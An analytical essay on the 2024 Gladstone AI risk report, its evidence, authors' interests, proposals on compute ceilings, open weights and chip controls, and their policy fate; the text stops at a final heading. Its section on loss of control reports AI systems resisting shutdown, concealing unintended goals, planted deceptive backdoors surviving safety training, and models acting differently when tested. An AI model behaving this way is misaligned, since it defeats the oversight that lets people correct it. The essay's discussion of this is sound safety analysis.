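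This was a sensible way to gather opinions on a new subject, since nobody keeps a register of AI risk experts from which to draw a random sample. But it can't show how common an opinion is among experts. If, hypothetically, 150 of the 200 people feared loss of control, that could reflect expert opinion in general or just how those people were chosen. The 200 also had different kinds of expertise; a cloud provider's engineer, for example, may know a lot about who rents computing power but very little about pathogens.

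The authors also held workshops at which specialists in weapons of mass destruction from several US agencies tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations. The workshops were probably a better test than the interviews, because the participants' task was to object. The workshops probably tested the claims about weaponization more thoroughly than those about loss of control. A specialist in biological weapons can say whether an attacker would struggle to obtain or spread a pathogen, but has no special knowledge of machine learning, which is needed to judge whether an AI system will resist its operators' attempts to turn it off.

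Jeremie Harris told CNN that the team's conclusions came from an "unprecedented level of access" to officials and companies. Such access is valuable because companies have little reason to publish the weaknesses in their own security, and their employees may describe them only in private. But outsiders cannot check most of what the team learned this way.

### What readers can check

Twelve of the fourteen entries in the bibliography of the plan's executive summary cite public sources, including company statements, press articles and written testimony to Congress. These sources are good evidence that leaders of AI companies expected AGI within the decade and that some had warned of extinction, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

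The other two entries are sections of Harris and colleagues' own 2023 survey. One is the only source cited in the summary for the claim that poor security at AI companies could let someone steal the most advanced systems and use them against the United States. The summary opens by claiming that AI is creating risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. Harris and colleagues support this with another section of their survey, a theoretical paper on whether optimal agents tend to seek power, Senate testimony by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an August 2022 tweet by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark predicted that AI would make malicious software much worse and guessed that this was one to two years away.

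The summary's citations are thin, but a summary has little room for evidence, so this doesn't show that the claims are wrong. The citations do show how often the authors relied on forecasts from people at the companies they were assessing. That is hard to avoid, because those people know the technology best. But three sources may provide little more evidence than one if the people behind them talk to each other and share the same assumptions.

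Private remarks are harder still to assess. Egan quotes the report's account of an employee at a well-known AI company who thought it would be "horribly bad" if a particular next-generation model became freely available. The employee feared that the model could "break democracy" if someone used its powers of persuasion to interfere in elections. The quotation doesn't identify the employee or the model, and it gives no measure of persuasive power. Developers have since published open-weight models far more capable than any that existed in early 2024, but a reader can't tell whether anyone released that particular model or whether it did what the employee feared.

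There was good reason to protect interviewees who might lose their jobs for talking, but the report could still have given readers more information without naming anyone. A table could have shown how many interviewees worked in each kind of organization and how many agreed with each main claim. An appendix could have listed the strongest objections from the workshops, with the report's responses.

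Harris and colleagues wrote that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that relevant experts should vet them. Gladstone published the 247-page plan on 11 March 2024, two weeks after delivering it. On the same day, *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "pretty great", though the poster had read only the executive summary and skimmed the rest.

### The estimates for 2024

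According to Egan, the report includes estimates by staff at frontier AI companies of the chance of an incident in 2024 with "global and irreversible effects." The estimates ranged from 4% to 20%, and the report warned that they were probably biased.

Bias could have arisen in several ways. People who agree to talk privately with a company known for warning about AI are probably more worried than their colleagues. Staff who spend their days working on frontier models may also overestimate how powerful the technology is. But employees who own shares in an AI company have a reason to believe its products are safe, which could bias the numbers in the other direction. Nobody can correct the numbers for these effects without knowing how large each one is.

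A range also doesn't show how opinion was distributed. It would be 4% to 20% whether all but one person said 4% or all but one said 20%, though the first group would be far less worried.

The question is also loosely worded. One person might think of a pandemic that kills millions, while another might count the release of a dangerous open-weight model, which is global because anyone can download it and irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. Two people with identical views of AI could therefore give very different answers, which may explain part of the gap between 4% and 20%.

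Because no such incident happened in 2024, a reader should trust the lowest estimate a little more than before, and it is possible to work out how much more. Suppose that at the start of the year a reader thought the lowest and highest estimates equally likely to be right. Those estimates put the chance of a quiet year at 96% and 80%, so a quiet year favors the lowest by

0.96 / 0.80 = 1.2

The reader's odds should therefore move only slightly, from even to 1.2 to 1 in favor of the lowest estimate, which is a probability of about 55%. If the risk stayed the same every year, it would take thirteen quiet years in a row to bring those odds above ten to one. But the risk won't stay the same, because the models and the precautions both change, so the quiet years may never give a clear answer about 2024.

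A single quiet year is more informative about extreme predictions. If someone had put the risk at 90%, a quiet year would favor the 4% estimate over theirs by nearly ten to one. The events of 2024 are therefore good evidence that catastrophe was not nearly certain that year, but they barely count against a risk of one in five.

The estimates show that some people close to the technology were seriously worried in private, which was worth reporting to the State Department. They are of little use for deciding how much money to spend on prevention, because they are the personal opinions of unnamed employees. Even a 4% risk is alarming, and no regulator would license a power plant with a one in 25 chance of causing a global disaster in its first year, but a regulator would also ask how the engineers had arrived at the figure.

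### The authors' interests

Gladstone had four people at the time, and TIME describes its business as running technical briefings on AI for government employees. According to HigherGov, the company's federal registration listed computer training as its main line of business. Parts of the action plan recommend that the government invest heavily in teaching officials how AI works, a service Gladstone itself sold.

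The $250,000 award was probably not much of an incentive. Split between three authors over thirteen months, it comes to about $77,000 a year each, before travel and other costs. People with their experience could have earned more by staying in the AI industry. Later business from officials who took the risk seriously would have been a larger incentive.

Gladstone did win later federal business, but what is known of it does not fit that suspicion well. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence* records an Air Force contract from June 2025 with a ceiling of $5 million, for which the Air Force received only one offer. Judging by its title, the contract is about using AI in flight tests, which has little to do with training officials in AI risk. It does show that the company had a commercial interest in good relations with the government, as most federal contractors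 do.

Another concern is that Beall may well have been planning a political campaign while helping to finish a study that was supposed to inform a government decision. He left Gladstone to found Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It launched on 11 March 2024, the day Gladstone published the report. The committee wanted Congress to pass AI safety legislation by the end of that year and hoped to raise millions of dollars, but did not disclose what donors had already promised. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*, a column published the day after the launch, describes Beall as still Gladstone's chief executive in January, within two months of the report's delivery.

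The Harris brothers became advocates too, though less partisan ones. They told VentureBeat that their next main effort would be briefing policymakers, with the aim of getting Congress and the executive branch to act in line with the plan. People who have publicly argued for recommendations will find it harder to withdraw them if the evidence changes.

The brothers answered doubts about their motives by pointing to their background. One of their companies had gone through the startup program Y Combinator when Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, ran it. According to TIME, they presented this as evidence that they had the industry's interests at heart. Jeremie Harris said they loved the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" but that it no longer applied when the possible harm was so large. He thought a disaster would hurt the industry too, because governments might then shut down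 AI research for everybody.

That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the brothers were hostile to technology, but it does not address the recommendation on training, which would benefit Gladstone whatever they felt about the industry. An agency could fairly easily solve that problem by taking the advice but buying the training from someone else.

Jeremie Harris also told VentureBeat that the government needed technical advice that was independent of big technology companies and of groups with ideological biases, and that Gladstone had set out to provide it. Independence from the companies was an advantage, since a company that builds frontier models has far more money at stake in how they are regulated than Gladstone had in training courses. But that independence was limited, because the brothers had developed their views partly through conversations with friends at those companies.

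The brothers' existing beliefs probably affected the report more than money did. They had been warning officials about AI for more than a year before the State Department issued its tender, and they gave up their previous company to do it. People with that history are likely to know the subject well, and also to conclude that it is as serious as they already thought. The department could have offset this by paying a second team, skeptical of the danger, to challenge the draft. The workshops partly served that purpose, but Gladstone organized them and decided what to do with the objections.

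## What did the report recommend, and do its arguments hold?

The Gladstone report is a plan to slow the development of the most powerful AI models until developers can show that they are safe, and to keep dangerous models from spreading in the meantime. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Several companies are racing to build AGI, and the race pushes them to neglect safety and security.
2. Poor security makes it easier for others to steal a model and use it as a weapon. Neglect of safety makes it more likely that a developer loses control of its own system.
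3. As advanced models, chips and methods spread, more people are in a position to cause either kind of disaster.
4. The harm could be extreme and irreversible, and nobody knows how likely it is, so the government should intervene and leave a wide margin of safety.

### The race between developers

The first company to build AGI may take most of the profits, so each company has a reason to hurry. According to a passage TIME quotes from the report, developers face an "intense and immediate incentive" to scale up their systems, but no such incentive to pay for safety or security measures that bring in no money. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the pressure also affected hiring, with companies increasingly choosing staff more interested in capabilities than in risks.

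Other specialists agree with the report about security. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why AI companies spend too little on it. A company that invests heavily falls behind rivals that don't, and a company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its systems. For example, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits are unaffected. Even a company with no rivals would have little reason to prevent harm to other people, so ending the race would not fix security on its own.

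The authors' own evidence on security was vivid but thin at first. *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a long essay by a writer on AI policy, reproduces a thread in which Edouard Harris wrote that staff at one developer had a running joke that their security was so bad they did more for the AI of America's adversaries than the adversaries did. Mowshowitz found it odd that nobody had reported a stolen model turning up anywhere. But a government that stole one would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of reports doesn't prove much.

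The Harris brothers later examined the security of data centers, hardware and staff more closely in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they concluded that attackers could steal models from today's top data centers, or disable the centers for months at fairly low cost. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris said that an OpenAI insider had found two critical flaws that would have allowed them to copy the weights of an important model. This is better evidence than a joke because it describes a specific way to steal a model, but it still comes from an anonymous source.

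### Weapons and loss of control

The plan's examples of weaponization include AI that finds unknown software flaws, runs disinformation campaigns or helps design biological weapons. According to VentureBeat, no AI system could fully carry out such attacks in early 2024. The cyber part of the forecast has held up well. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, now describes frontier models with "remarkable cyber capabilities" and warns that little time remains to fix weaknesses in US defenses.

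The argument about loss of control is more abstract. An AI system that is very good at achieving goals will find strategies that its developers did not foresee. Many of those strategies involve gaining power, because money, computers and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. A system whose goals differ from the intended ones could therefore resist correction without malice. This could happen only if developers built a system this capable, it pursued its goals persistently, and its training failed to give it the goals they intended.

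The report concedes that "there is no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, according to Krietzberg's March 2024 news article, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*. It adds that there is no evidence an AGI would behave safely either. The report relies on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach it says has "significant limitations". Krietzberg also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, who went further in 2023, saying there was "no science" in claims about extinction.

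That was too strong even in 2024. Mowshowitz points to Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment, in which researchers planted deceptive behavior in a model and found that safety training did not reliably remove it. He also cites signs that a Claude model could tell when someone was testing it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, said in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) that AI systems could plausibly end up with unintended goals, conceal them and resist attempts to remove them. Experiments like Anthropic's show that some of the behavior in the theory can occur, but not how often it would occur in a much more capable system, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

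Mowshowitz accepts most of the report's analysis but thinks it leaves out a danger. The report attributes loss of control only to failures of technical alignment. He argues that people could also lose control of AI that does exactly what its users intend, because competition rewards companies and governments that hand more and more decisions to machines. A license that required proof of alignment wouldn't prevent this.

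He also doubts that the report would persuade an informed skeptic. It relies on three insiders, out of more than two hundred people interviewed, to show that developers were unprepared for loss of control. A skeptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried. The staff estimates of the chance of a global incident in 2024 have a similar weakness. Krietzberg reports that Edouard Harris later said the team had asked only five to ten people, and that those working on the most advanced systems gave the higher numbers.

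### From danger to remedy

METR shared many of the authors' fears, but its priorities for the government included working with developers on security and writing narrow standards for how and when to measure dangerous capabilities. Both are much milder than a legal limit on the size of models.

David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, doubted the danger but agreed with much of the plan. He told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". He supported better security for the AI supply chain and thought the plan's main proposals offered good directions for policy, though he doubted that laws could control AI. He also thought AGI was a long way off, partly because models made many factual errors. That view looks less convincing now that models are much more capable. But his support for the security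 measures never depended on AGI, since a stolen model can do damage long before it outperforms people at everything.

Harris and colleagues argue for stronger action partly because AI advances so fast that events could overtake ordinary policymaking, and a government that waits may lose its options. Mowshowitz adds that waiting could lead to more intrusive regulation. As long as only a few companies can train frontier models, officials can watch those companies and their data centers. Once dangerous models have spread, containing them would mean policing every device that can run or modify one. However, he complains that the report doesn't answer what he considers the best objections to regulation, which are that governments often regulate badly and that large companies can turn the rules to their own advantage.

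The wide margin of safety is supposed to come from "defense in depth", the principle in the plan's title. Several controls overlap, so that if one fails, others still work. If three controls each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a thousand. But the plan's licensing thresholds, training limits and chip controls all depend on the fact that training a powerful AI model takes an enormous amount of computation. These controls would all weaken if developers found a way to train such models with much less, though better security at AI companies would still help. Adding more controls that depend on computation therefore gives less protection than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

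### The five lines of effort

The authors group their proposals into five "lines of effort":

| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, for the next one to three years | An AI Observatory to monitor the field; temporary safety rules for developers; a task force to oversee them; controls on the AI supply chain |
| Preparedness | Working groups across agencies; training for officials; a list of warning signs; contingency plans |
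| Safety research | Federal money for research on AI safety, security and technical alignment; standards for developers |
| Licensing and liability, for the long term | A new regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration; civil and criminal liability; emergency powers |
| An international regime | Safeguards in international law; an International AI Agency to check compliance; joint supply-chain controls with allies |

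The interim safeguards are meant to buy time for Congress to act. The executive branch would have to find authority for them in existing law. Mowshowitz says the report names four possible statutes, including the Defense Production Act, but acknowledges that they might not apply. If they don't, the fallback is to ask companies to comply voluntarily. He doubts that the major developers would agree to pause on request without much stronger evidence of danger. Step one of the report's argument supports him, because a company that fears falling behind its rivals is unlikely to stop just because an official asks.

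The preparedness work is less controversial, and the regulator's rules would depend on it. Contingency planners would estimate how much warning the government needs to respond to a dangerous new model, and the regulator would set its rules to provide that much time.

The research proposals include a warning that testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and that a capable model may recognize a test and behave differently. A regulator that issues licenses on the basis of tests would face both problems. The report's reliance on computation therefore makes more sense, because an official can measure how much computation a developer used without having to trust the model's behavior.

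Under the liability rules, developers would have a duty to prevent accidental harm, protect their models' weights and stop their systems from breaking into other people's. A developer below the licensing threshold could choose to follow the stricter rules in return for protection from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Liability works best when a company can pay for the damage, which no company could do after a global catastrophe. Mowshowitz notes that the report doesn't discuss compulsory insurance, which would at least put a price on the risk in advance.

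The plan provides for criminal penalties and for emergency powers to suspend licenses or halt AI development across the industry. Companies could later sue for their losses if the government had acted without justification. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece, objected to prison terms for unauthorized AI development and linked the authors to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Mowshowitz denies that the movement funded Gladstone or had links to it, and such links would not show that the plan is wrong. Mowshowitz thinks prison is a reasonable penalty for a developer who defies an order to stop, but finds the proposed crime of breaching a license's conditions too vague.

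The international regime is the least developed part of the plan. Mowshowitz asks why China would sign an agreement that the United States and its allies had designed to restrict the spread of AI, and what the response would be if China refused. The Harris brothers have since grown more pessimistic. Jeremie Harris told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that officials who had negotiated with China saw no possible deal under current circumstances. Any agreement would need a way to verify compliance, and he said the hardware for that did not yet exist. If he is right, the United States would have to apply the domestic limits alone for years.

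### The breakout timeline

Harris and colleagues use the "AI breakout timeline" to decide how strict the limits should be. This is the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, an AI system equal to the current best. The term resembles "breakout time" in arms control, which is how long a country would need to produce enough fissile material for a nuclear bomb. Harris and colleagues give the example of rules under which training an equivalent of GPT-4 would take 18 months on worst-case assumptions. They expect regulators to choose their own figure and revise it.

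A simple formula shows how the approach works:

training time = computation ÷ (chips × speed × utilization)

Computation is the number of arithmetic operations the training requires. Speed is the number of operations one chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the report.

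Suppose a GPT-4 equivalent takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and each chip runs at 35% of the Nvidia A100's rated speed of 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second. One chip then does about 1.09 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 5.2 × 10^21 over 18 months (about 47 million seconds). Training the model in that time would take about 3,900 chips. To keep an actor at least 18 months away from a GPT-4 equivalent, officials would therefore have to stop it from using more than 3,900 such chips.

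Suppose researchers learn to train the same model with a third of the computation. The same 3,900 chips would then need only six months, and officials would have to lower the limit to 1,300 chips to restore the 18 months. If efficiency tripled every year, the limit would fall to about 430 chips after two years and 144 after three. Those 144 chips would fit in eighteen eight-chip servers, which someone could hide in an ordinary office building.

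Faster chips have the same effect. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so 3,900 of them would finish the original training run in less than six months. The threefold gain in efficiency would cut that to about two months.

The calculation applies only to actors that do not already have large numbers of chips. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay said Meta had 350,000 H100s. At 35% utilization, that many chips could do 2 × 10^25 operations in under two days. Only a law or a license requirement can delay companies like Meta.

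### A legal ceiling on training computation

The most contentious proposal is that Congress ban training a model with more than a certain amount of computation. The new regulator would set the limit, raise it as evidence of safety improved, and lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. A limit directly addresses the race, since a company has less reason to fear that a rival will get ahead if neither may train a larger model. TIME reports that the authors also hoped it would slow the development of faster chips.

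Mowshowitz describes a four-tier example in the full report. Special requirements begin at 10^23 operations. From 10^24, developers must meet much stricter rules and protect the weights. A score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, can also put a model in this tier. The top tier, above 10^25, covers development judged too risky for now. An outside estimate puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the example would have banned a model that millions of people were already using. TIME, by contrast, describes a possible ceiling just above the computation used for GPT-4.

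Mowshowitz supports a system of tiers but considers these thresholds far too low. He argues that the government would have to either force companies to withdraw existing models or give the owners of those models a permanent monopoly. He suggests 10^27 as the lowest realistic ceiling, a hundred times higher than the report's. Edouard Harris replied that all the numbers were examples meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

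That reply is partly fair, since many readers did mistake the examples for recommendations. But the examples also show what the report's principles can require. A regulator who thinks the thresholds are too low has to accept a shorter breakout timeline or assume something less pessimistic than the worst case. Developers have since trained models with far more computation than GPT-4 used, so a ceiling at the example's level would now outlaw nearly every frontier model.

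Greg Allen co-wrote the 2017 study for the director of IARPA and by 2024 headed an AI center at CSIS. Responding to TIME's summary of the proposal, he thought adoption of the ceiling "extremely unlikely" without some outside shock. He said US policy at the time used computation thresholds to trigger extra reporting and regulation, not to ban training. Mowshowitz answered that a year or two earlier, experts would probably have called reporting thresholds just as unlikely. Allen's prediction is a good reason not to rely on a ceiling, but it doesn't show that a ceiling would be a bad idea.

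Joel Meyer, a former Department of Homeland Security official who led the creation of its first AI task force, raised a more substantive objection in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024). He said that because many countries are developing AI, holding back American development would put the United States at a disadvantage and delay medical and scientific benefits. Meyer was by then an executive at an AI software company, which had an interest in light regulation.

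According to Mowshowitz, the authors reply that their rules would not affect most American AI work, that safety unavoidably requires some loss of speed, and that better security helps the United States by making its models harder to steal. The theft argument is convincing, but it supports security requirements, not a ceiling. A ceiling that binds only American companies gives up part of their lead, which is justified only if the next American model would be more dangerous than a less careful country building such a model first.

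Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends the use of thresholds in AI law but warns that those based on computation may become obsolete as training grows more efficient. Commenters on Mowshowitz's essay added that a ceiling would speed up that change, because companies that couldn't use more computation would work harder to get better results from what they were allowed. The report suggests that the regulator could consider blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but admits, according to TIME, that this might harm the US industry and prove unworkable. Such research also helps people run AI more cheaply for ordinary purposes, so blocking it would harm many people besides frontier developers.

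### A ban on publishing powerful weights

The report also urges the government to consider urgently whether to outlaw publishing powerful models' weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. The worry is that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions and retrain it for an attack. If that happens, "you just take the damage," Edouard Harris told VentureBeat. He acknowledged that researchers learn useful things about safety from open models and said the team had spent a lot of time looking for alternatives to a ban. Nobody could yet measure how dangerous an open model could become after retraining, and he wanted controls until someone could.

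Allen sympathized with the worry but asked whether developers would move to Europe. US law could punish a company in California for publishing weights, but Americans could still download models published by foreign companies. The report relies on the international regime to solve this problem, but the necessary agreements may take many years. Until then, a ban could leave the rest of the world with just as many open models, but fewer of them American.

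R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes a small developer who warned that people working from "dorm rooms and dining tables" could not comply with licensing rules. The thresholds partly address this objection. On the assumptions in the illustration above, training a model at 10^23 operations takes about 250,000 chip-hours, which would cost $500,000 at a hypothetical $2 per chip-hour, so few people in dorm rooms would need a license. But many small developers start from weights that a large company has published, and a ban on publishing weights would deprive them of these even if they never needed a license.

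Four months after the Gladstone report came out, the Commerce Department reached a different conclusion about releasing model weights. It saw no need at that point to restrict companies from making key components of powerful systems widely available (Fortune, 2024). The two positions are closer than they look, because Edouard Harris was worried mainly about future models, while the department was judging current ones. They still differ on who should bear the burden of proof, since the department was willing to wait for evidence of harm and the report held that by then it would be too late.

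### Controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. TIME quotes the authors' view that regulating the spread of advanced chips may be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety from AI. They suggest the government could tie export licenses to technology on the chip that shows whether someone is using the chip in a large training run. That would also help verify a treaty.

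The report raises the objection that excessive controls could strengthen foreign chip industries. A Chinese company that can't buy American chips has a reason to buy Chinese ones, and the money helps Chinese manufacturers improve. Once they catch up, the US government loses its influence over the supply. Controls that work in the short run can therefore undermine themselves later, and a government has to decide how much a few years' delay is worth.

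Some evidence supports the short-run effect. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had complained in 2024 about how badly American export controls hurt the company. A complaint from someone who wanted the chips is more convincing than praise from the policy's supporters, but it doesn't show how long the delay lasted.

On-chip monitoring looks harder than it did in 2024, when Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that it offered new ways to verify treaties. In 2025 he still liked the idea but warned that designing and manufacturing new chips takes a long time. His brother added that their contacts doubted whether a tamper-detecting case could withstand a determined government with full control of the chip. IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, has promoted a simpler idea, verifying a chip's location. That would help officials find smuggled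 chips, but it wouldn't show what their owners are using them for.

### What strong open-weight models change

The breakout timeline measures how long it takes to train a model from scratch. Someone who can download an equally good model doesn't need to train one. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second, so the delay is only hours for any capability that an open-weight model already has. Stealing a model also avoids the need to train one, and training a new model on an existing one's answers saves much of the work.

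In July 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, which performed about as well on many tests. Even if officials had imposed an 18-month breakout timeline on the day of GPT-4's release, people could have downloaded a comparable model before the timeline ended.

Open models may now take less time to catch up with closed ones. In a 2024 report by the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that studied open weights, the company Stability AI said that an early open model had taken about 28 months to approach the performance of a closed one. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023. The figures measure different things, since some Chinese models are closed. But many of the strongest open-weight models now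 come from Chinese companies, which an American ban would not reach.

Suppose chip controls would force an actor to spend 18 months training an equivalent of today's best model, but someone publishes an equally good one after seven months. The actor then waits only seven months. Tightening the controls until training would take three years would not lengthen that wait, unless the controls also slowed down the company that publishes the model.

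Chip controls still limit how many copies of a model an actor can run. If a model needs eight chips, someone with 3,900 chips can run about 490 copies, while someone with a single server can run one. A shortage of chips would restrict a large cyber campaign, which may need to run many copies at once, but someone who wants help with a pathogen may need only one. The case for chip controls is therefore stronger for some kinds of weaponization than for others.

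The record so far suggests that the authors were too cautious about GPT-4 itself. Equivalent models have been freely available for more than two years, and no catastrophe of the kind they feared has followed. Mowshowitz had predicted that within a year, the release of the weaker GPT-3.5 would hardly matter. But this is weak evidence about newer frontier models, which can do much cyber work that GPT-4 could not. If companies publish models with those abilities, attackers will have them too.

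To enforce a ban on publication, a regulator would now have to compare each new model's abilities with those of the open models people can already download, and repeat the comparison whenever a company in any country published a better one. The amount of computation used in training would be a poor guide to the added danger, because publishing a model weaker than existing open ones adds little danger however much computation it took, and a model trained with little computation could still add a lot if it were far better at finding software flaws.

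## What became of the report's recommendations?

There is no public evidence that the US government adopted any of the Gladstone report's main proposals because of the report. Some later policies resemble its milder proposals, but most of those ideas have older or better documented origins. The government has since taken the opposite course on the boldest proposals, including licenses for frontier models and a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models.

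### The first response

In March 2024 neither the State Department nor the White House took a public position on any recommendation. The department confirmed that it had commissioned the report but did not endorse it. Egan quotes Robyn Patterson, a White House spokesperson, who called President Biden's executive order on AI the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" to deal with the technology's promise and risks. Patterson added that the administration would keep urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. She was defending existing policy, since the order was already more than four months old.

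There is still no known public statement on whether the bureau added AI to the dangers it monitors, but its later spending suggests that it considered at least part of the subject its job. In late 2024 the office that had funded Gladstone offered $4 million, sixteen times the Gladstone award, for work on AI models that design molecules. The State Department's call for proposals, *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, invited applicants to look for weaknesses that someone could exploit to make weapons, test safeguards and write international guidelines. It justified the project by citing journal papers showing that a model built to find new drugs can also find chemicals about as potent as nerve agents.

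Another of the office's 2024 calls is closer to the Gladstone report. The office sought projects to improve the cyber and physical security of AI research around the world, and poor security at AI companies was one of the report's main themes. This call is the best candidate for a direct effect of the report on its sponsor. But the office had already asked about the security of AI research in its 2022 tender, so its existing interest could explain both the report and the later call. That interest may have come from the briefings that Gladstone's founders gave before the tender, in which case the briefings influenced the office more than the report did.

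The bureau no longer exists under its old name. In July 2025, the State Department merged it with the bureau responsible for arms control and gave the lead on AI threats to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. Before the merger, the arms control bureau also had an office working on AI and national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability*. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary in charge, told the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the department previously "did not anticipate or respond to" the ways adversaries could weaponize new technology.

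The two calls for proposals contradict that claim, which taken literally means that the bureau did nothing about AI after receiving the report. DiNanno made the claim while defending a reorganization. The merged bureau even revived the competition on molecular models, and the State Department (2026) was answering applicants' questions about it in June 2026. Perhaps the old bureau took up particular AI dangers close to its existing work on weapons but never formally decided to monitor AI as a whole.

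### A test for influence

Officials could have borrowed from the report without saying so, or reached the same conclusions without reading it. Four kinds of evidence help to tell these cases apart:

1. A policy document cites the report.
2. An official who took part in a decision says that the report affected it.
3. A policy shares a detail with the report that other sources do not explain.
4. The policy came after officials could have read the report.

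A citation shows that somebody knew of the report, but officials also cite documents to support decisions they have already made. An official's account is usually better evidence of what changed a decision. The authors' account is weaker evidence, because a company that advises governments benefits from appearing influential. Timing can rule out influence but does little to establish it, since every AI policy adopted after March 2024 came after the report.

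A detail that appears in both the report and an AI plan is stronger evidence that the report influenced the plan if officials were unlikely to include it otherwise. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that officials who followed the report would always include chip controls, and officials who had never seen it would include them 95% of the time. Finding chip controls in the plan would then multiply the odds of influence by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05. Suppose also that 10% of officials who followed the report would copy its 18-month breakout timeline, but only 0.1% of the others would come up with the same one. Finding that timeline in the plan would multiply the odds by 100.

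This test can miss private influence. A briefing might persuade an official who never writes down where the idea came from. The report may therefore have influenced a policy that fails the test, but nobody outside the government has grounds to say so.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order that Patterson praised, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. A letter on AI legislation from the Office of Sen. Jack Reed (2024) summarizes the parts about extreme risks. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters. Cloud companies had to report when foreign customers trained such models. NIST was to write guidance on evaluating AI for cyber and biological dangers, and the Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether a model's answers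 could help someone make weapons.

These were reporting duties, and no developer needed permission to train a model. The threshold was also ten times the level at which the Gladstone report's four-tier example would have stopped training altogether. The order came four months before Gladstone delivered the report, so the finished document cannot have influenced it. The authors were already interviewing and briefing officials in 2023, and something they said may have reached the order's drafters, but there is no public account of this.

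The administration spent the following year carrying out its own order. It requested $65 million for the Commerce Department's AI work, including an institute at NIST to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, according to IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration’s FY2025 Budget Proposal*. The budget came out the day Gladstone published its report, too soon for the report to have affected the figure. In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* listed a coming requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a safety framework. It also announced a task force to help companies build data centers. The administration was unlikely to ask Congress to limit what developers could train while it was speeding up data center construction.

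### Licensing in Congress

Congress came closest to the report's licensing proposal in April 2024, five weeks after Gladstone published the report. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed that developers of the largest models notify an overseer before training them and obtain a license before releasing them. The overseer could be an existing department, a coordinating body or a new agency. Low-risk models could be licensed for open release, while riskier ones might be restricted to vetted customers.

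Much of the senators' proposal resembled the Gladstone report. But the senators took their threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, and said so. They limited the license to four dangers (biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons) and left out loss of control, which is half of the Gladstone report's argument. They also proposed no ceiling on training.

The senators cited a different study commissioned by the State Department, in which the department's International Security Advisory Board examined AI and arms control. Bonnie Jenkins, then the under secretary for arms control, had requested the study, ExecutiveGov reported. The senators may not have chosen it over the Gladstone report. According to their notes, they last checked most of their online sources in February 2024, so they had probably done their research before the Gladstone report was public.

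The Senate leaders the four had written to published their own AI plan that spring and largely avoided the subject. In June, Romney complained that the United States had taken "no regulatory action" to restrict AI that could have existential consequences, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). In December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned their framework into a bill that would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill had not passed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

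California lawmakers who worried about loss of control also avoided licensing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a state bill on frontier models, stated that the bill neither created a licensing regime nor banned AI above a computing threshold. The analysis took its warning about human extinction from an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. The fears in the Gladstone report were therefore reaching legislators by other routes, which makes it harder to attribute a legislator's fears to the report. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

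### The change of course in 2025

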